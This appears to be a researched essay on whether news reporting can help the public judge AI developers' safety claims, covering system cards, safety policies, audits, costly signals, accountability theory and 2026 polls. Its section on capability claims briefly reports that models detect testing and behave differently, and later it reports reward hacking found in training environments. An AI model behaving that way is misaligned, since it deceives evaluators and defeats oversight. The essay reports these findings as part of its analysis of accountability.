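# Can news media convey credible information about AI developers' safety claims to the public?

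## What do AI developers claim about safety, and what makes a claim credible?

AI developers are the companies that build the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They make many safety claims, which are public statements about what their models can do, how well the built-in protections work, how the company has behaved, what it will do later and how large the dangers are. Governments have begun to write rules around these claims, though much of the evidence for the claims stays inside the companies. Most people hear of safety claims only through the news, in a sentence or two.

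An outsider could check some safety claims in an afternoon, but there are others that nobody outside the company can check. A news report that treats both kinds alike gives readers little basis for judging them.

### The documents behind the claims

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided to withhold from general release because of its hacking abilities.

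A frontier safety policy covers a developer's conduct across all its most capable ("frontier") models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that twelve developers have published one, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) and Preparedness Framework (OpenAI). In it, the developer names levels of dangerous capability, commits to testing for them, and states what it will do when a model reaches one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that lawmakers have since drawn on these policies in writing California's SB 53 and other laws.

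Risk reports are newer. Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models. In it, the company must assess the overall danger and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the danger. Anthropic may black out passages to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law.

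Very few newspaper readers will open these documents. The company usually posts them with a short announcement. Reporters at specialist outlets read some of the detail and call a few researchers, while general newsrooms rely on the announcement or the specialists' coverage. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) described the direct link between developers and users as a gap, because users cannot verify what they hear. They wanted outside parties such as auditors to check the claims and pass on the results. They also credited much of what was then known about harms from AI to academics and investigative journalists, who had limited access and often worked against the developers' wishes.

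### Five kinds of claim

Capability claims concern what a model can do. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher. Outside testers could check this if the company gave them the model early, for long enough, and with more access than a chat window. Users find out within days of release whether a model can do what its developer says it can, but claims that it cannot do something take months to settle because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic conceded that ruling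 out the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A short news item can easily omit that concession and report only the company's conclusion.

Anyone with an account can help test a developer's safeguards. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic says it expects its protections to continuously prevent its models from making individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The protections include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. One successful attack disproves a strong claim about such a filter, but no number of failed attempts proves the filter sound. A successful attack will become known within days or weeks if the attacker boasts about it, but may otherwise stay secret for years. A claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests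 is less firm than it looks, because the figure depends on which requests the company tried and who judged the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that developers typically withhold the list of requests.

Claims about a developer's internal conduct are much harder to check. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of its published safety goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how new data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. Staff know whether the report exists and is any good, and an auditor with a right to see documents could find out in weeks. Everyone else depends on a leak, a lawsuit or a former employee's account, which may never come. Even an unflattering disclosure can be hard to interpret. According to the newsletter The Signal (2026), Anthropic disclosed that more than 10% of the practice environments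 in which it trains its production models had been flagged for faults or for "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Newspaper readers cannot judge that figure because they have no way of knowing whether a well-run company would find 1% or 30%.

Promises should be the easiest claims to check, because a reader only needs to compare them with what the company later publishes and when. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, in which the company promises to publish, with each major release, the scope of its tests, the results for each category of danger it tracks, and its reasons for going ahead. Anyone can check the next system card against that list the day it appears, though OpenAI reserved the right to redact or summarise.

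AI developers change their safety commitments over time. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the policies and found 392 material changes in revisions that the company had explained at least in part. For 64% of these changes, readers could not have learned from the explanation alone what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if we exclude cases where the company named the general area of a change but left readers to find the rest. Across all the revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were vaguer about weakenings than about strengthenings. In one case, Google DeepMind deleted "e.g. 2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Language models did much of the coding and only Zhu checked it by hand,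 so the exact percentages should be read with some caution, but anyone can check the individual examples by comparing the published texts.

The last kind of claim is an estimate of future risk. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic assessed the degree to which its systems pose catastrophic risk in several categories. Experts with an unredacted copy can judge the reasoning, but no test can settle whether the estimate is right, and waiting to see what happens provides little evidence. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%. A year without disaster had a 99.9% chance on the company's figure and a 99% chance on the true one, so it hardly favours either. Definitions of "catastrophic" also differ. California's law, in the text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold for a catastrophe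 at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. These meanings differ in scale by several orders of magnitude, so readers can't tell how severe a reported "catastrophic risk" is unless the reporter says which one applies.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims come with the least evidence that outsiders can check. Researchers can often rerun an ordinary benchmark because its code and test questions are public. When a developer concludes that a model poses low risk to society, outsiders usually get only a written account. This ranking is the researchers' judgement and doesn't rest on a count of cases, but it fits the examples above. They also distinguish descriptive claims (the model got a certain score on a test) from normative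 ones (the model is safe enough to release). News readers mostly want the normative kind, which comes with less evidence to check.

### Measuring credibility

How much should a reader believe a claim that she cannot check? It depends on who else would have made it. Suppose that developers are either safe or unsafe and the reader does not know which sort she is reading about. A claim is credible if a safe developer is much more likely than an unsafe one to make it, or to be able to back it up. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this: the probability of the claim coming from a safe developer, divided by the probability of its coming from an unsafe one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, then gives

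odds after = odds before × P(claim | safe) ÷ P(claim | unsafe)

Suppose, for illustration, that safe firms say "our model is safe" 95% of the time and unsafe firms say it 90% of the time. A safe firm is then only about 1.06 times as likely to make the statement as an unsafe one (0.95 ÷ 0.90). A reader who thought a firm had a 50% chance of being safe would raise her estimate to about 51% after hearing the statement, and she would learn almost nothing more from a hundred newspapers repeating it. Her estimate would change more if the firm did not make the statement, falling to 33%, because safe firms fail to make it 5% of the time and unsafe firms 10%.

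Now suppose the firms face an audit, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as a rigorous examination by outsiders with access to non-public information. Suppose also that safe firms pass 90% of the time and unsafe firms 30%. A safe firm is then three times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass raises the same reader's confidence that a firm is safe from 50% to 75%. A safe firm is one seventh as likely to fail (10% against 70%), so a failure lowers her confidence to 12.5%. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach only 43% after a pass.

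How much a pass tells the reader depends heavily on the share of unsafe firms that pass, here 30%. If a lax auditor passed 80% of them, a pass would raise the reader's confidence that a firm is safe from 50% to just 53%, little better than the company's own word. So a news report that a model "passed an independent safety review" is missing its most useful fact unless the reporter adds how often careless developers pass the same review, which often nobody knows.

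### Cheap talk and costly signals

Unsafe firms would say "our model is safe" nearly as often as safe ones, because the claim is equally easy to make whether it is true or false, and both kinds of firm gain if people believe it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Cheap talk can inform when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a friend gives directions. When their interests conflict, the listener knows that the speaker has a reason to distort the truth and discounts the claim, even if the speaker is honest. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, examines the same problem between states, where failing to convey private information credibly can lead to war.

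A costly signal avoids the problem because it is more expensive for a developer that lacks the quality it claims. Suppose that passing the audit publicly earns a company $100 million in new business, and failing publicly loses it $100 million. A safe firm with a 90% chance of passing can expect to gain $80 million by volunteering (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100). An unsafe firm with a 30% chance can expect to lose $40 million (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100), so it declines. Agreeing to the audit is therefore some evidence of safety even before the result is known. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* applies the same reasoning to economic sanctions: only a government that cares enough about the issue will bear their cost.

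An expensive signal helps distinguish careful firms from careless ones only if it is more expensive for the careless. An advertising campaign about safety fails this test because both kinds of firm pay the same amount. Audits can also become less informative in two ways. First, if a pass is worth more than about 2.3 times the loss from a failure, unsafe firms will gamble on the audit too, and only the result, not the decision to be audited, will carry information. The second and worse problem arises if companies can hide their failures. An unsafe firm that can try three times and publish only a success has a 66% chance of at least one pass, assuming that the attempts are independent, while a safe firm is almost certain of one. A reader who hears of that pass should raise their estimate that the firm is safe from 50% to about 60%, instead of to 75%.

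CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed four ways for AI companies and governments to make signals costly. A sender can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money at the start that it can't recover, for instance on testing facilities. It can commit to later costs, such as continuing verification. Or it can pay up front for something it may earn back over time, such as models that are easier to interpret.

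Frontier safety policies belong in the tied-hands category, which is where Zhu's findings matter. A commitment ties a company's hands only if somebody notices when it is broken, and it constrains the company very little if the company can reword it unobserved. Some of the wording is also loose from the start. Anthropic's 2026 policy describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", though the company undertakes to grade its progress on them in public.

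Law can penalize false statements. California's SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Before passing it, legislators exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. Developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue have lighter reporting duties, according to the California State Assembly's summary. For a company at or above that threshold, the maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. An objection posted with *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, on the forum LessWrong, is that companies may find it safest to stop talking about catastrophic risk. If safe and unsafe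 companies stopped at the same rate, readers would lose those claims and couldn't infer from a company's silence whether it was safe.

### From belief to accountability

A reader can judge a claim correctly and still have no effect on the company that made it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on European government, gives the classic account of what else has to happen. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The forum learns what the actor did, then questions and judges the conduct, and the actor may then face consequences. For an AI developer, those consequences could be the loss of users or staff, a lawsuit, or a new rule.

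Bovens argues that transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing a document doesn't oblige anyone in particular to read it or ask questions about it. A system card that no one examines completes, at best, the first step toward accountability. Bovens also notes that the forum that judges need not be the one that punishes. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste but must leave enforcement to parliament. A newspaper is in much the same position, although Bovens counts damaging publicity as a consequence in its own right. Sometimes the public doesn't get the information needed for even the first step. Under SB 53, developers send a state office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

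Companies' own writing about safety is weakest on the third step. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using searches for seven words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability". They coded what each text covered and then how it was worded, a method known as critical discourse analysis. The documents assign responsibility for safety to nearly everyone, including governments and users, but leave unclear who would answer for actual harm. The companies present safety as a process that never finishes, because no laboratory can foresee every use of a model. That reason is true as far as it goes, but the framing makes a safety claim hard to refute, since any failure can be treated as another lesson. The companies also gain authority by comparing their work to nuclear plants and aircraft testing, though inspectors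 with legal powers oversee those industries.

The study covers only three companies up to July 2025, and its readings are interpretive. De and colleagues set out to criticise corporate language, so they were unlikely to praise it. They did not test how ordinary readers interpret the documents. Any developer, careful or reckless, could write much of what they quote, such as OpenAI's statement that it "is committed to keeping powerful AI safe and broadly beneficial". But they also found companies calling for enforceable rules on publishing risk policies and test results, and such rules would burden a reckless developer more than a careful one.

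## Can people who pay little attention hold a company to account?

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s that it can be reasonable for voters to know little about public affairs, and that they may still be able to keep politicians in check. Their reasoning applies only partly to AI companies, mostly because companies don't stand for election.

### Why ignorance can be rational

In *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that a rational person learns one more fact about politics only if it is worth more to her than the time it takes. For a voter, that worth is the benefit of getting the better party into office multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the election. If the better party would be worth $10,000 to her and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of being decisive, studying the candidates is worth at most a tenth of a cent.

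A voter will still pick up some politics from what Downs called the stream of "free" information, such as talk at work or the car radio. He gave four reasons she might seek out more: she enjoys it, she expects a very close election, she wants to sway other voters, or she wants to lobby the government. Everyone else does best to stay ignorant, even though most people would gain if the whole electorate were well informed. Each voter gets those benefits whether or not she studies the issues herself, so each leaves the studying to others. A government can solve the same problem for national defence by taxing everybody, but Downs thought it could not sensibly force people to be well informed.

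A customer has an advantage over a voter in that she always gets the chatbot she chooses, whereas her vote almost never decides who governs. The political scientist John Zaller (1999), in *A Theory of Media Politics*, drew a similar distinction between political news, which people can ignore without harm to themselves, and health news, which might lengthen their lives. By this logic, a user has good reason to find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. She has almost no reason to find out whether the company's safeguards would stop somebody else from building a weapon, because cancelling her subscription would leave her in nearly as much danger as before. Most of the claims in frontier safety policies are about dangers that, like this one, a user can't escape by switching chatbots.

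### Scanning for trouble

People who won't study an issue closely can perhaps still watch for signs of trouble. The media scholar Michael Schudson proposed this in *The Good Citizen* (1998), where he described a "monitorial citizen" who scans the headlines and studies an issue only when something seems wrong. He compared such citizens to parents at a swimming pool, who look idle but will jump up if a child gets into difficulty. He also pointed out that people already leave much of their medical care to doctors and handle some themselves, and he wanted democratic theory to allow a similar division of labour.

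Zaller's *Theory* works out what news such people would want. They want to hold politicians accountable with as little attention and effort as possible, so they prefer short reports on what is likely to happen to them. When leading politicians disagree, they take an interest and want to hear both sides. Agreement bores them because nothing is at stake, and constant quarrelling tires them. Zaller deduced this from Downs's premises rather than from polls, in which people claim more interest in politics than their habits show. If he is right, ordinary readers will pay little attention to a developer's safety claim, true or false, until somebody prominent disputes it.

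In this theory, reporters want an independent voice in the news, and they turn negative when politicians try hard to control the coverage. A company that releases its risk findings together with a ready-made announcement is doing something similar, and could expect some hostility whether or not it deserves it. The tone of a story is therefore weak evidence about whether the company's claims are true.

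Four years later, *A New Standard of News Quality* (Zaller, 2003) used these ideas to set a standard for journalism. Zaller thought most critics of the press assume a "Full News" standard, by which the news should equip citizens to form opinions on all the major issues of the day. He proposed a less demanding standard for popular news, which should work like a burglar alarm, alerting people loudly to acute problems and otherwise leaving them alone. The idea came from a 1984 paper by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. Congress rarely searches for wrongdoing itself. Instead, it sets up ways for people with a grievance to raise the alarm, which takes less effort and may also catch more, since a search covers only a sample of what agencies do.

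Zaller wanted the alarm used only for important issues, though they need not be emergencies. Coverage should be focused, dramatic and entertaining, and appear in so many places that few people can miss it. Political parties and responsible interest groups should have ample opportunity to express opposing views. The alarm should ring at irregular intervals and "not too often". He still wanted reporters to look for small problems before they grew, and he kept the Full News standard for outlets with an elite readership.

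Zaller cited as evidence Douglas Arnold's study of how local newspapers covered 25 members of Congress, 22 of whom sought re-election. The papers ran an average of 81 articles on the general election in the five races where the incumbent lost or nearly lost, compared with about 18 in the other 17 races. However, the *Chicago Sun-Times* ran only 16 articles on one of the five close races. Zaller also had an assistant look up the nine complaints the House Ethics Committee had ruled on since 1990, and the local paper had covered all of them.

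These numbers are small, and in every case someone else had found the problem first. Zaller intended the public to rely on others in this way. Party activists read the voting records, a serious challenger comes forward if a record looks weak, and the contest is everyone else's signal to pay attention. He also assumed that drama helps people learn, but admitted that he could cite no evidence for it.

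### When the alarm keeps ringing

Bennett (2003) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*. He argued that American news already behaved much as Zaller recommended, and that the result was a stream of alarms about scandals and dangers that were often trivial or imaginary. A householder may be fined for repeated false burglar alarms, but Zaller's standard includes no penalty for false alarms and no way to detect them. Outlets do lose readers who tire of being frightened, but Bennett saw little sign that this made outlets more careful.

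Bennett's main example is crime reporting in the early 1990s. Murder rates in the United States were falling and other serious crime was roughly flat, while television showed more and more of both. Politicians took up the subject, and states passed "three strikes" laws that put many people in prison, often for relatively minor offences. Bennett found little sign that the laws had reduced crime.

Bennett also worried that the news may fail to sound an alarm when something is badly wrong, because the press tends to wait until officials quarrel in public, and because some problems are too complicated or too expensive to investigate. His example was the many congressional seats that nobody seriously contests. Zaller was content for the news to ignore those races, but Bennett thought they might be a scandal that no insider had any reason to expose, since incumbents and many interest groups benefited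 from it. A weakness shared by all the leading AI developers could go unreported in the same way.

Zaller's article had anticipated part of this. He said at the start that his standard did not deal with accuracy. He also conceded that outlets hunting for drama might dupe the public, but replied that irresponsible reporting is a danger under any standard, and that the remedy is to educate reporters, not to make the news duller. This defence is weak, because better training does nothing about the commercial pressures Bennett described. Bennett preferred that newsrooms keep the Full News ideal as a check on which alarms they raise. Strömbäck reached a related view in *In Search of a Standard*, which asks what different kinds of democracy require of the news. He argued that where citizens are supposed to punish bad performance, the facts have to be right, and that the burglar alarm standard is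 too lax about accuracy.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI developer breaks its safety promises in 5% of weeks, and that the news raises an alarm in 80% of those weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, that makes 50 weeks with a breach and 40 true alarms. How far a reader can trust an alarm then depends on how many false alarms the news raises in the other 950 weeks.

| Over 1,000 weeks | False alarm in 20% of the other weeks | False alarm in 2% of the other weeks |
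|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 190 | 19 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 17% | 68% |
| Alarms per year | 12 | 3 |

With the noisy alarm, a reader who believed every story would be wrong five times out of six. The main problem is false alarms, because weeks without a breach are so much more common than weeks with one. Even if the news caught all 50 breaches, an alarm would be right only 21% of the time. A 17% chance of a breach may be reason enough to spend two minutes reading further, as the parents in Schudson's example would, but it is a poor reason to drop a product or denounce a company. After a year of mostly false alarms, most people would have stopped paying attention to them.

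Zaller's rule that alarms should not ring too often helps only if editors can tell which stories to drop. If they cut the noisy alarm from twelve stories a year to three by dropping stories at random, each remaining story would still have a 17% chance of being right, and the news would catch only about a fifth of the breaches. Blanket coverage can also mislead. If two outlets investigated separately and both found a breach, the chance would rise to about 46%, assuming their mistakes were unrelated. If fifty outlets repeated one report, the chance would stay at 17%, though the fifty would look far more convincing to someone scanning headlines.

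Silence can also be informative, but only when the news catches most breaches. If the news catches 80% of them, a week without an alarm lowers the chance of a breach from 5% to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, which is plausible for conduct inside a company, a silent week lowers the chance to only about 4%, which gives readers little reassurance.

### Letting other people do the checking

People who don't have time to study a question can copy the answer of someone who does. Zaller cites Arthur Lupia's 1994 study of five complicated insurance measures on the California ballot. Voters who knew only which groups supported each measure sorted out the measures nearly as well as voters who knew the details. That shortcut works because most people can guess what an insurance company wants from an insurance law. It is harder to guess what an AI researcher quoted in a newspaper wants, especially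 if the article leaves out who pays her.

Lupia and McCubbins worked out when it makes sense to rely on a speaker. In their model, as Lupia (2004) summarises it, a speaker tells a voter that one of two options is "better" or "worse". He may lie, and she is unsure what he knows and what he wants. With nothing else to go on, she will be persuaded only if she believes that he shares her interests and knows the answer, which a worried friend usually doesn't know.

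In the model, three outside forces can give listeners a reason to trust a speaker when they otherwise lack one: a chance that somebody verifies the statement, a penalty for lying, and visible, burdensome effort by the speaker. A review of *The Democratic Dilemma*, the 1998 book by Lupia and McCubbins, gives the example of jurors, who believe witnesses they have never met because lawyers cross-examine witnesses and the law punishes perjury.

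A penalty deters a lie only if it is large enough to make the lie unprofitable. If a false statement is worth $10 million to a company and has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $100 million. Even if California caught every lie, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would by itself deter only lies worth less than that. The penalty or the check must also be known to readers to make a claim more credible to them, and a two-sentence news item will seldom mention it.

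Heavy news users might monitor a company on everyone else's behalf. Prior (2014), in *Conditions for Political Accountability in a High-Choice Media Environment*, examined whether they could do this for politicians. Cable television and the internet let people who prefer entertainment avoid the news almost entirely, while enthusiasts took in far more of it than before. By his rough count, total news viewing did not fall, but fewer people accounted for more of it. The average American household watched 11.4 minutes of network news per weekday in 1980, the peak year, and about 20 minutes a day of cable news alone by 2004. The attention of these heavy users may be enough, because a politician who thinks that someone might be checking has a reason to behave even if most voters know nothing.

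Prior's two conditions are that the watchers want roughly what everyone else wants and that they can reach everyone else. His American survey data are fairly encouraging on the first condition. News enthusiasts are older than other people but differ little from them in education, income or race, and as a group they lean neither left nor right. But they are much more partisan. Nearly 40% of those with the strongest taste for news identify strongly with a party, against 25% of those with the strongest taste for entertainment. Prior concluded that news enthusiasts represent other people well when a politician has plainly abused power, but less reliably on questions where people's interests differ.

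For AI, the closest equivalent to plain abuse is a false statement or a broken promise. Enthusiasts and pessimists can both see that a company promised to publish its test results and then didn't. They may disagree about how much danger is worth accepting for faster progress, and people who follow AI closely may be more enthusiastic about it, or more afraid of it, than the people they would represent. The second condition is harder to meet. Prior warned that officials can ignore alarms that they expect never to reach most voters. A developer could likewise ignore a complaint that circulates only among readers of specialist outlets, unless those readers include its own engineers or the lawmakers who regulate it.

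### No election day

Voters in Downs's model judge a government mainly on the period just ended, and they all do so on the same day. This lets an opponent collect a politician's failures for years and present them when people are ready to listen. The politician knows this, so he has to worry even about a vote that nobody noticed when he cast it. Customers never reconsider an AI company all at once. A rival developer could publicize the company's failures, but attacking another developer's safety record invites questions about its own. A story about a company therefore has to influence people in the week it appears, unless a lawsuit or a parliamentary hearing later revives it.

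Blame is also harder to assign. Strömbäck observes that voters who want to punish failure have to know what went wrong and who was responsible. A ballot at least lists the candidates, but a passenger misled by an airline's chatbot may not know which developer's model it runs on, or whether the developer or the airline was at fault.

Customers can punish a company without waiting for an election. Someone who cancels a $20-a-month subscription is certain to cost the company $240 a year, whereas her vote would almost surely have changed nothing, but the company will barely notice the loss. If the danger is to the public at large, she gives up a useful product and gains almost no protection, so Downs's problem applies here too, and each customer has reason to leave the boycott to others. People who use a free version, or whatever their employer has chosen, have even less to withdraw.

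Employees and investors are fewer and better informed. Downs explained that some people find it worth becoming expert in a policy because they are few, so each has real influence, and because their income depends on it. A senior researcher at an AI laboratory is in that position. She can find out that the company skipped a test without reading about it in a newspaper, and her resignation may hurt the company more than the loss of thousands of subscribers. But she also depends on the company for her salary and perhaps her shares. Large investors have the resources to read the risk reports, and they have reason to act when unsafe conduct threatens revenue or invites lawsuits, but much less reason when the harm would fall on other people.

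That leaves lawmakers, who can act for everybody. Downs was pessimistic about this because most people earn their income from one or two sources and spend it on hundreds of things, so producers lobby hard on the policies that affect their industry while consumers barely notice them. He gave tariffs as the notorious example. Similarly, an AI developer has nearly everything at stake in an AI law, while a typical voter has many other concerns. News coverage can narrow that gap if it persuades lawmakers that voters would care once they heard about the issue, even if few have heard yet.

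False alarms weaken all of these sanctions. Suppose a breach would cost a company $10 million if everyone believed the story, and people punish the company in proportion to how likely they think the story is to be true. With the noisy alarm from the table, each story costs the company about $1.7 million. The company faces such a story 80% of the time if it commits a breach and 20% of the time if it behaves well, so good behaviour saves it only about $1 million. With the quieter alarm, each story costs about $6.8 million and good behaviour saves about $5.3 million. A $3 million safeguard would therefore be worth its cost only with the quieter alarm.

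Delayed harm also makes AI developers harder to hold to account. Voters often feel the effects of bad government in their wages or rent before the next election, but a developer that neglects a catastrophic risk may look exactly like a careful one for years. By the time the harm comes, the executives may have left and the investors may have sold their shares. Until then, the news media can raise an alarm only about things like a skipped test or a quietly reworded promise, which have no victims and make dull television. Some of the eventual victims may never have used the product, so they can't respond by cancelling a subscription. For example, if a hospital shuts down after criminals attack it with the help of an AI model, a patient can sue if she can find out which model the attackers used, or she can write to her representative.

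## What does the public know and believe about AI developers?

People can monitor a company only if they have heard of it and know roughly what it promised. Polls from 2026, nearly all of them American, suggest that most people have heard a fair amount about AI. But they seem to know little about what the companies have promised, many can't tell the developers apart, and very few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. Readers can easily mistake evidence on one of these points for evidence on another, especially when a headline gives a percentage without the poll question.

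### Hearing about AI

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 adults conducted in June and July, found that 76% said they had heard, read or seen at least "a moderate amount" about AI, and 5% had heard nothing. Specific stories also reach many people. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. The poll ended on 20 September, soon after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears of human extinction.

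Both figures are self-reported, and it is easy to say yes to a pollster who has just described the story. An open question avoids that problem. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of extinction risks, has asked Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers as aware. The share was 7% in the first survey, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest, from 2026. The group recruits its 300 participants on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take surveys, and they may follow technology more closely than most people do. With samples that small, the latest rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The group puts little weight on the 34% figure but thinks the increase is real, and suspects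 that press attention helped cause it.

Even a lurid story about an AI developer doesn't reach everyone. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April. One question described how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, and asked how people felt about it. Without being asked whether they knew of the incident, 13% said they had never heard of it, so the true share is probably higher.

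The Annenberg survey asked how much people had heard but not where, so it is harder to say how much came from the news. Using AI products seems to affect how much people hear. Among heavy users, 91% had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 53% of people who had not used AI in the past month, though people who are keen on AI may both use it more and hear more about it. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 53% had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real, while 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up. Personal experience therefore reaches at least as many people as hearsay does when users can see the fault themselves, but it can't show them whether a company skipped a test.

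### Knowing the facts

In the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, 45% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, 34% "just some" and 19% hardly anything. These are self-ratings, and respondents may well have overstated their knowledge.

Eom and colleagues came closer to an actual test by asking whether people agreed with true and false statements about hallucinations. About 74% agreed that an answer might be wrong even when the AI sounds definite, and 68% rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Only 51% rejected the claim that a well-written prompt will always get the truth, and 31% neither accepted nor rejected it.

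But this is knowledge about a product, and people can learn much of it by using one. A test of knowledge about safety claims would cover, for example, which company promised to publish its test results or what California's SB 53 requires. Eom and colleagues asked no such questions, nor did the Annenberg Public Policy Center or Verasight in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults.

A rough substitute is how often people decline to answer when a pollster lets them. Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe. 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. In March, Quinnipiac had asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. If half the audience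 is unfamiliar with the dispute, a reporter who writes that a company has "revised its safety policy" needs to explain that there was a policy and what it said before.

### Telling one developer from another

In March, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, asked 2,187 registered voters which companies on a list they had heard of. The list included an invented firm called Moros, which only 1.8% claimed to know, so the other answers are probably honest. At least 92% had heard of each of the old technology giants. Far fewer had heard of the newer AI companies, which are often less familiar than their chatbots, which Verasight asked about in June.

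| Developer and chatbot | Had heard of the company (Alvarez and colleagues) | Had heard of the chatbot (Verasight) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 74% | 90% |
| Anthropic, Claude | 47% | 51% |
| xAI, Grok | 15% | 51% |
| DeepSeek (same name for both) | 42% | 31% |

The gap for xAI is too wide to attribute to sampling, although the two samples differ, as the DeepSeek row shows, and Verasight printed the maker's name beside each chatbot, including Musk's beside Grok. A headline saying that xAI has broken a safety promise would mean nothing to many people who know what Grok is. Knowledge of the companies also varies by education and party. Anthropic was 26 points better known among people with a postgraduate degree than among those with only a high school education, and 20 points better known among Democrats than Republicans.

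People can recognize an AI company's name without having a view on its safety record. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that when 1,566 registered voters were asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google led with 10%. Veleonis, an advisory firm, released the May survey jointly with the pollster co/efficient. Both sell advice about public opinion, so they gain if companies worry about it. The 59% also combines people who distrust all eight companies with people who don't know which to trust. But 54% of the same voters chose Google as the leader in online search, so they weren't simply unwilling to pick a company.

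Slingshot's spoken answers are better evidence on this point, though they don't provide a percentage. Slingshot named six companies and their products and asked people whether they had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Opinions of Grok depended more on what people already thought of Musk than on the product.

Some people do distinguish between AI developers, however. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic placed 15th and OpenAI 68th in a ranking of 100 prominent companies by reputation. The Harris Poll, which compiles the ranking, chooses the companies by asking Americans which ones have the best and worst reputations. About half of voters had not heard of Anthropic in March, so its position presumably reflects the opinions of the better-informed half. Those people could judge Anthropic by something concrete.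 It had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it. Slingshot Strategies found that the refusal won praise across party lines. Turning away such a powerful customer is costly and easy to explain in a sentence, but it is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic tests its models properly.

Another survey seems to show the opposite. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 18- to 34-year-olds. More than 75% said they didn't trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, compared with about 70% for OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. In the Veleonis survey, Amodei's ratings were 33 points more negative than positive, but this was better than Altman's (51 points)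 and Zuckerberg's (66). Age may explain some of the difference. Some respondents may also have said they didn't trust Amodei because they had never heard of him.

### How much it matters to people

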